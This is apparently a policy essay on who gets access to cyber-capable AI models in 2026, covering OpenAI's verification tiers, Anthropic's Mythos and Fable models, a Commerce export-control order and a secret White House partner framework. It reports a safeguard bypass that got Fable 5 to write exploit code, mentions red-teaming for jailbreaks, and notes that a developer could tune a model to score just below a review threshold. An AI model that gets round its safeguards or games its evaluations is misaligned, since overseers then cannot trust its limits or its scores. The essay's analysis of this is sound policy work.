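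Millrace's application would probably run into a problem first, because the company earns its money by testing other companies' software. Daybreak Access doesn't cover that work, so OpenAI should refer Millrace to the partner program. The rules are a little unclear here, since they also allow tests on other people's systems with explicit permission. Suppose Millrace limits its request to in-house research and continues with the application.

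OpenAI would learn from the published checks that Millrace is a registered company and that the person who filled in the form is real, because that person must show a government ID. It would also have a description of the firm's work and a signed statement that everything on the form is true. An ordinary business check would probably reveal any sanctions on the holding company, and the terms forbid using the model to assist sanctioned entities.

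The holding company's name might come up too. Business checks of this kind often require a company to name its main owners, and OpenAI's internal review may go further. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, although it gives no criteria. But OpenAI's onboarding instructions don't mention owners or parent companies, and Millrace's own address is in Ohio.

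The investor behind the fund is much harder to find. Even if Millrace named its parent, OpenAI would need to trace two more layers of ownership and then learn something about the investor that isn't in any company register. The published checks don't cover who can dismiss Millrace's directors, who lends it money, or whether the parent's home country has a law like China's 48-hour rule on reporting vulnerabilities.

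Monitoring would not make up for this. Millrace's staff could search for flaws for a year, from the right addresses and within the rules. If the parent then asked for a copy of the findings, an employee could email one, and OpenAI does not monitor that email. The August terms forbid Millrace to share its credentials or access with third parties, but they do not specifically forbid giving the findings to a parent company. If the fund sold the holding company to a worse owner, Millrace would have to tell OpenAI only if the form had asked about its owners.

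### The argument for broad access

OpenAI mainly argues that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, proposed to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using clear criteria and increasingly automated checks. The two companies' models were about equally strong. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*.

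This is a good argument in Larkfield's case. Larkfield was probably too small for Glasswing, but under OpenAI's system it could apply for Blue based on who it is and what it wants to do. Verification also makes users more accountable, because a person who has shown a passport can't easily come back under another name after a ban, and an investigator knows whom to ask about a suspicious request.

In practice OpenAI has been less open than the argument suggests. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 participating companies and organizations. Five were also launch partners in Glasswing, and most of the rest were large banks and technology companies. The criteria also aren't very clear to applicants who fail. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, an applicant reports passing the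 Persona check and being refused anyway. Support replied that it could not explain or change the result. OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but it still doesn't tell them why they failed.

The more serious objection is that an identity check establishes who people are, but not what they intend or who can pressure them. Someone with a clean record can decide to attack a former employer, and the parent company can pressure an honest engineer at Millrace. OpenAI partly accepts this in *Request Daybreak Access*, which states that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside other safeguards. The model itself is one of those safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more cautious about a user's intent and to stay within the scope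 that the researcher sets, but a dishonest researcher can set a scope that allows misuse.

Identity checks seem about right for Blue, because the models still refuse most of the riskiest requests and a great many honest defenders need help. They are too weak on their own for Red, where a model completed 95 percent of those requests. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view, since it has closed Red to individual applicants and approves organizations separately for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that in June, at the US government's request, the company limited a preview of the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI therefore also chooses organizations one at a time for its most dangerous models, and a firm like Millrace could get through unless someone asks who owns its parent company.

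## The South Korean carrier and the June 2026 export-control order

In June 2026, US officials looked into the foreign ties of a South Korean telecommunications company in Project Glasswing and believed it had links to China. On June 12, ten days after Anthropic announced its new partners, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, without a license. Officials said their findings about the company contributed to the shutdown of both models.

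### The evidence about the Korean company

Most of this account comes from a Washington Post article of June 15, which relied on two anonymous White House officials. As Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarizes it, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organizations that were to get Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had given access to about 50 others but did not name them for several days, during which the administration began to consider export controls. When the administration received the names, it found the Korean company among them. A person familiar with Anthropic told the Post that the Korean company lost its access as soon as the problem was discovered.

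The numbers are plausible, since 111 and 50 add up to about 160 and Anthropic had announced roughly 150 new partners on June 2. But Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* describes the 111 as organizations Anthropic still planned to add, while the 50 already had access. If so, Anthropic had given the 50 access without asking, which would annoy officials more than a late list. No export rule covered the models at the time, so Anthropic was not breaking one.

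It is also slightly unclear which list the company was on. Gyu (2026), in *Did the U.S. government’s export restrictions on Anthropic’s model*, writes that officials found it on the list Anthropic had submitted, which could mean the 111. In that case the administration had approved the company itself. The other two accounts put it among the 50, which seems more likely because it explains why the delay mattered so much.

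The Post did not name the company, and South Korea's three main carriers all denied involvement. LG Uplus said it had never applied for Mythos, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. KT said an internal review had found no such problem. SK Telecom, which had joined Glasswing earlier in June and obtained access to Mythos, said the anonymous claims were unconfirmed and that there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China."

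No official has said publicly that the carrier was SK Telecom. That is the natural inference, but KT's answer leaves open whether KT had access too. SK Telecom's 2025 sustainability report, which is not a regulatory filing, lists a holding company in Beijing, an office in Malaysia and a company in California. This suggests that SK Telecom does business in China, but it is not evidence that anyone in China owns the carrier or can give it orders.

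The officials did not explain what the alleged links were, so the carriers could only deny them in general terms. "Ties to China" could mean a Chinese shareholder, a loan from a Chinese bank, a Chinese supplier or a sales office in Beijing, which carry very different risks. CFIUS would have to establish which of these applied.

An earlier report sounded more alarming. On June 13, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one unnamed person, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, which could have meant that spies had broken in. Two weeks later, the same outlet connected the concern to the Korean provider in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026), so the "group" may have been a customer that Anthropic had admitted. An Anthropic spokesperson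 told Albergotti that the White House did not raise Chinese access in its talks about the export controls. That is compatible with the Post's account if the two sides had dealt with the Korean company earlier.

### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of the safeguards. The model identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

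Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to senior officials on June 11. It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. The Post, whose story blames Anthropic's handling of partners, disclosed a possible conflict of interest: it is owned by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman.

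The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 that evening the company received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model.

The order was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license for a named item or use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This letter was far broader, requiring Anthropic to get a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs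 on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

Under US export-control rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered a Canadian working in Ohio on a temporary visa, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards.

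Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The claim about nationality checks is credible for Fable 5, a product offered to hundreds of millions of people, because an email address, a payment card and a location do not reveal a person's citizenship.

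Mythos 5 had few enough customers that, given a few weeks, they might have been able to sort their staff by nationality, but this would have been harder than checking a list of employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated systems, so a foreign contractor may use a model without logging in to it.

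### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily over the next two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, and foreign Glasswing partners still had no access.

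On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands. His announcement appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in more than 99 percent of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon found, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Citing a letter seen by Reuters, DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them. Officials had told the Post that the trouble started with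 the Korean company, but Anthropic's account of the settlement mentions neither that company nor any new checks on who owns a partner.

The government also kept some influence that did not depend on a license. In the same June 30 post, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on restoring Mythos 5 to the rest of its domestic and foreign partners. Export rules no longer prevented it from doing so. A foreign bank still waiting for access would have found it difficult to tell who was making the decision or how to contest it.

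### The government's case and Anthropic's

Officials said they had tried persuasion first. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an unnamed official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours." Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, and denied that the controls were connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

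Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' account of the letter in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. An official said Anthropic alone received such a letter because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos.

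This argument has some merit, because a government that believes a model on general sale is dangerous cannot wait months for a public rulemaking, and an is-informed letter takes effect the same day. If Anthropic did take days to name 50 partners, officials also had some reason to doubt its assurances about its safeguards.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was trivial and the response disproportionate. It said it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details. The flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known, according to the company. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also reproduce the code that exploited a flaw.

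Anthropic argued more broadly that one narrow bypass of a model's safeguards should not be enough to recall it. The company doubts that any developer can prevent every such bypass, and said that recalling models on that basis "would essentially halt all new model deployments." Before the launch, testers from the US government, UK AISI and private organizations worked with Anthropic's own teams to attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end.

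Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release. It wanted Congress to create a transparent process for doing so, grounded in technical facts, and it thought this order met neither standard.

Anthropic has the better evidence about the bypass, even though it ran most of the comparisons. If a small, older model can write the same exploit, an attacker gained little from the bypass. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The CAISI researchers' reported view of the safeguards therefore makes the order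 harder for Commerce to defend. However, the officials' request for a fix was feasible, since Anthropic had one in less than three weeks.

The bypass also does little to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had that model with fewer safeguards, so a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Concern about who the partners were would explain it better. Lutnick did not explain his choice, so this is an inference, but it fits the Post's account that officials had been considering controls for weeks before Amazon came forward.

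The process did little to help outsiders decide between these explanations. Kessler confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. On June 18 four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask which tests Commerce had relied on, whether it had held other models to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

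### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, let Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

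The second power is a poor match for an order that covered the whole world, because the risk that Russian military intelligence will obtain a model does not obviously justify keeping it from a hospital in Leeds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the military-intelligence concern some factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

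A more basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but the model stays on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau told companies that letting people use software remotely is not an export if the companies do not hand over the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

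Commerce could answer that a model differs from ordinary software because distillation could turn access into a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument legally weak because the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer one to recover something like its source code. The bureau has also stated that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it.

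Another theory is that some of the models' answers could be exports. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some attack software may be a controlled item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that a working exploit a model writes for someone abroad might therefore be an export. But this would justify a control on certain answers, and Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole. To justify the broader control, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to block those answers, and that depends on the disputed bypass.

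The law fits best where a foreign national handles the model weights, because the weights are the technology itself. In practice, this means some of Anthropic's own researchers. Rozenshtein thinks a lasting rule of this kind would make it very hard for American developers to recruit the foreign talent they depend on. Commerce had the least interest in excluding these researchers. It was mainly worried about foreign customers, for whom its legal position was weakest.

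Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, took these objections to court. It sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Its complaint also raised a free-information argument based on a separate US law on economic emergencies, which protects the exchange of "informational materials" from government controls.

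Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with little to vacate, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Courts sometimes continue with such a case if the agency could easily do the same thing again. To argue that it could, Legion could cite Kessler's statement to the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. The threat of another order may therefore matter more than any precedent, because a developer that wants to avoid another shutdown has good reason to cooperate even if it expects to win in court.

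### Nationality as a test

Suppose Larkfield had been using Mythos 5 in June, and one of its two security engineers was a Canadian who had worked there for nine years on a visa. The order would have barred the Canadian but not the other engineer, an American, even if the American was careless with passwords.

The order would not have barred Millrace, the security firm with the foreign parent, either. Millrace is incorporated in Ohio, so it is not a foreign person under the definition, whoever owns it. If its eleven employees are Americans, all of them could have kept their accounts. The parent company would have needed a license to use the model, but it could have asked Millrace for the findings. Whether sending them would count as an export depends on the untested theory about answers.

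A nationality rule would also do little against people who lie about their identity. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distillation had used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and people using false identities can claim to be American. The rule would not have reliably prevented the April leak of Mythos either, because several people shared one contractor's access and the system could not identify which of them was using it.

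The nationality rule does guard against some real risks. A government can pressure its citizens abroad through their relatives at home, and a foreign company may be subject to a law like China's on reporting software flaws. The rule also needs no investigation. If officials suspect one company among 160 and have only a weekend to act, excluding all the foreign ones will exclude that one without anyone having to confirm the suspicion. This may be defensible for a few days, but after that the lack of investigation becomes a problem, because the rule treats BT and NATO the same as a company run by Russian military intelligence.

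French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the shutdown a "wake-up call," and British member of parliament Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been using Fable 5, Nolan reported. The Japanese government, which had planned to use the models for its cyber defenses, began talking more to OpenAI and Google. Japan's response is better evidence than Latam-GPT for RUSI's forecast that excluded countries will look elsewhere, although Japan turned to other American companies rather than Chinese ones.

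American defenders lost access as well. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that an order meant to stop attackers ended up hurting defenders. Glasswing partners in the United States went two weeks without Mythos 5, and any flaws they would have found in that time went unfixed for longer, though nobody has estimated how many there were.

Commerce seems to have decided that sorting individuals by passport was unworkable, at least for Mythos 5. The June 26 exemption depended on whether the government trusted the employer, so Larkfield's Canadian engineer could have gone back to work if Larkfield had been on the list. That is a better test, but Lutnick did not publish how he had decided which employers to trust. All the organizations on the list were American, so a carrier in Seoul could not have learned from it what would make a foreign company acceptable.

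## The White House list of trusted partners

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a role in choosing who gets early access to powerful AI models. The executive order is public, but the administration has not published the rules it wrote under the order or the names of the organizations it has accepted.

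### What the order says

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

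The test is only about cyber capability. The order would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, so it probably doesn't cover OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners." The developer can also "collaborate" with the government to select those partners.

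The order places the 30 days before release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a developer finishes a model on September 1 and uses the full period, the government has the model until October 1, when Larkfield and the other partners can start searching their code. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the developer chooses when to release the model to the public.

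A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days for its review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The difference matters to defenders because Glasswing turned up thousands of serious flaws in its first weeks. A developer can reduce the delay by running the government's review alongside its own testing. But officials later encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible, which makes the review more accurate but moves it to the end of the schedule, when a delay is hardest to accommodate.

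The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial models. The NSA has the expertise, but it also breaks into foreign computer networks, and for up to 30 days it would have a tool for finding software flaws that the software's owners would not have. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model during that time, but leaves the details to the framework.

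The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The closest it comes is a statement that early access should "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure." It does not address an organization's owners, its security or its ability to fix what it finds. It also sets out no application procedure, deadline for a decision, duty to give reasons or appeal. As executive orders usually do, it states in its closing provisions that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

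Another part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help smaller organizations get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate." It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Local utilities are Larkfield's customers, so the order seems intended to provide some benefit to organizations of about this size. It does not specify how one of them would get onto a list of partners.

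Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government has no veto and that developers keep control over when they release. That is right about the order itself, but the clause only stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a license. It doesn't limit agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Commerce could therefore use export-control law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

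### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The framework was not due for another five weeks, so there were no agreed rules to follow.

OpenAI had planned an open launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his post on the change with "Bad news," and explained that the government had requested the limited preview. The company said at the time that a staggered rollout was not its preferred way to release a model.

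Accounts differ on how much say the government had over who was on the list. OpenAI referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government," according to a statement reproduced by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Read literally, this may mean only that OpenAI told officials who was on the list. Constantin says Washington approved the partners, and the Miami Herald reports that OpenAI agreed to approve access one customer at a time.

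The procedure is probably better described as approval, whatever either side called it. Two weeks before the preview, the same administration had forced Anthropic to take two models offline. If OpenAI sent officials 20 names and they objected to one, OpenAI would very likely drop that partner.

The restriction lasted twelve days. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on July 8 that the broad launch could go ahead. A White House official disputed that the administration had given a "green light," saying OpenAI did not need one.

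Most excluded defenders probably lost little by waiting twelve days, but outsiders learned nothing about how to qualify next time. Nobody has explained why these 20 organizations were safer or more useful than others, or what changed by July 8. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted. He blamed a lack of preparation, since the current administration had not hired the experts that such work requires. Khan's work for Biden means he is not a neutral judge, but OpenAI made a milder version of the same point when it noted that the standards called for in the order did not exist yet.

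### Gold Eagle

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The administration launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle.

That week CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that under Gold Eagle the White House would also decide which companies could use new models. The government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts, which left the future of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt.

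The evidence for this is weak. CNBC had two anonymous sources for the general claim that the administration was taking control of access, but only one for Gold Eagle's role in it. Quartz based its story on CNBC's, so it isn't a second source. The order's text doesn't support the claim either. It assigns the clearinghouse work on flaws and patches, and covers the selection of partners in a separate section. The source may have known of a plan that went beyond the order, or may have confused the two programs.

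A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases by private companies, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." That is hard to reconcile with the events of June. By officials' own account of the South Korean dispute, the administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos. The denial may be legally accurate, but officials had clearly been vetting partners.

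Consulting the clearinghouse about partners would make some sense. A body that tracks patches can see which software makers fix their flaws quickly and which don't, and a developer has trouble learning this from an application form. If Larkfield had left the last 40 reported flaws in its pump software unrepaired for a year, Gold Eagle might know. The clearinghouse would be a good source of evidence about competence, even if somebody else chose the partners.

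### A framework for invited companies

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Two days later, the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, officials went through it with staff from leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that these included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

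Companies that were not invited could not read the framework. WilmerHale had expected the definition of a covered model to be a focus of agency rulemaking in the months after the order. That rulemaking, which would normally have let outsiders comment, did not happen. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* points out that the order never required the administration to publish the framework.

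Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings and spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with access limited to some employees and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

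These are sensible precautions. The reference to storage may mean that the government would hold a copy of the model's weights, though Axios does not say so. If it did, strict precautions would be essential. But these rules all cover the government's own review. Axios found no comparable rules for the partners, who would have the model next, and it was still unclear who they would be or whether foreign governments could qualify. The order likewise calls for protection against leaks and insiders when the government has a model, but includes no specific protections for when a bank or a software company has one.

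The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. It states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they have been released. A list of partners would be pointless for a model that anyone can already get, but this means the framework doesn't cover the models that developers can't withdraw. This gap could soon become a practical problem. In the week of the Gold Eagle launch, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that CNBC described as largely matching Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

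In a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers because their competitors don't know what the framework says.

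This argument is only partly convincing when applied to developers. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so most of those that haven't read it don't need to follow it yet. A company approaching the frontier is worse off, because it can't tell when the framework will start to apply to it or plan for a month's review. Prospective partners arguably have the strongest complaint, because a company like Larkfield would have had no way of learning what it must do to get on the list, whereas OpenAI at least attended the August meeting.

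### Releases since August

Later that month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership in the trusted partner program might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America." Companies that wanted to join were having trouble finding out how it worked. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on October 13. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House had separately asked for a US review before British government testers received new models. No criteria for partners are known to have been published since.

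Developers have kept releasing models in the meantime, and the government's role in choosing who gets them has been hard to see. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so if the NSA's threshold covers any model, it very likely covers Astra. But the NSA's assessments are classified, and there is no public list of covered models.

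Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not seem to have had a list of early partners. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), software developers, paying individuals, businesses and universities all got it on November 17. The government may well have had it earlier, since the 30-day review does not require an announcement. Users still have to go through Daybreak Red to get access with fewer refusals.

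Claude Mythos 5.2 remains restricted, but Anthropic chooses its users through its verification program, and the government takes part only for the top tier. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) invites government security teams to apply for access through the same program. Those admitted use the model on Amazon's cloud service for US government work.

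So CNBC's source seems to have been wrong, or at least to have overstated things, in saying that all future rollouts would need approval for their partners. Government approval may apply only in the weeks before a covered model goes on sale, which would fit both the order and the June preview. Or officials may see more lists than the companies disclose. Applicants can read Anthropic's requirements for Mythos 5.2 but not the requirements for the White House list.

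### Whether "voluntary" means anything

Officials say that participation is voluntary, and the order's text supports this. Just Security argues that the government could hardly make it mandatory, because a mandatory license would need a basis in statute, the order cites none, and courts would quickly block a license imposed without one.

Critics reply that companies comply because they fear what happens if they don't. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had established a de facto licensing system, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, usually on the opposite side politically, reached much the same conclusion.

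The critics are mostly right, at least about the summer. OpenAI did something it publicly said it did not want to do. The July warning from Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department added to the pressure. The legal limits that Just Security describes help only a company that refuses and goes to court, and that company could lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled. The autumn releases fit the official account better, though a company that has learned what officials will accept may stop proposing anything else.

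The pressure works even better on the choice of partners than on releases. Suppose OpenAI sends officials a list of 50 partners and the officials object to Larkfield. OpenAI would lose only one small customer by dropping Larkfield, but would risk a dispute over a model worth billions of dollars by keeping it. It will drop Larkfield even if the objection is weak, and even if it would have fought a ban on the whole release.

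Larkfield would then find it very hard to complain. OpenAI could tell it that the government had concerns, or tell it nothing. The White House could answer, as it did in July, that such decisions rest entirely with the companies. The order gives Larkfield no right to sue. Other laws might, and the order cannot override them. But a court would probably want to see a decision by an agency, and the official position is that no agency made one. A formal license would be more coercive, but if Larkfield were refused one, it would have a written decision from an office it could sue.

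For this reason, some critics want the government to go further. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that section 3 lays the basis for a mandatory system by creating a government test for when a model has become dangerous, but then rules such a system out. Anthropic also wanted Congress to create a formal process. A statute could set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, which a voluntary arrangement need not include.

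The best argument against a formal system is that it would be slow. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, responded to Kimi K3 by writing, "This is how you lose the AI race," and argued that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. If an open model can do nearly the same things within months, a partner list that takes months to approve protects nobody. This argument supports short deadlines and a limited scope, but not secrecy. Applicants who have to guess at the rules will send the wrong documents, and someone will then have to sort out the mistakes.

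### What has to stay secret

Axios reported that the White House would keep the framework private, and the White House declined to comment. Even so, there is a reasonable security argument for keeping parts of the system secret, especially the test itself.

A developer that knew the test's tasks and threshold could train a model to score just below the threshold and avoid the review. A foreign government could learn from the tasks which attacks American agencies fear most, and some tasks may contain real flaws that nobody has patched. The order sensibly classifies the test and lets officials share the results with developers. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats rival developers alike. Members of Congress or an inspector with a security clearance could check that without publishing anything.

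Intelligence about applicants must be secret too. An agency may have learned from an intercepted call or an informant that the investor behind Larkfield's Delaware fund reports to a foreign security service. Publishing the evidence could end the intercepts or endanger the informant. It is less clear whether the names of accepted partners should be secret. A list would help thieves choose targets, but several companies have announced their membership in Glasswing, so they evidently think the risk is tolerable. The government could let each partner decide whether to disclose its name, and publish only how many organizations applied and how many it refused.

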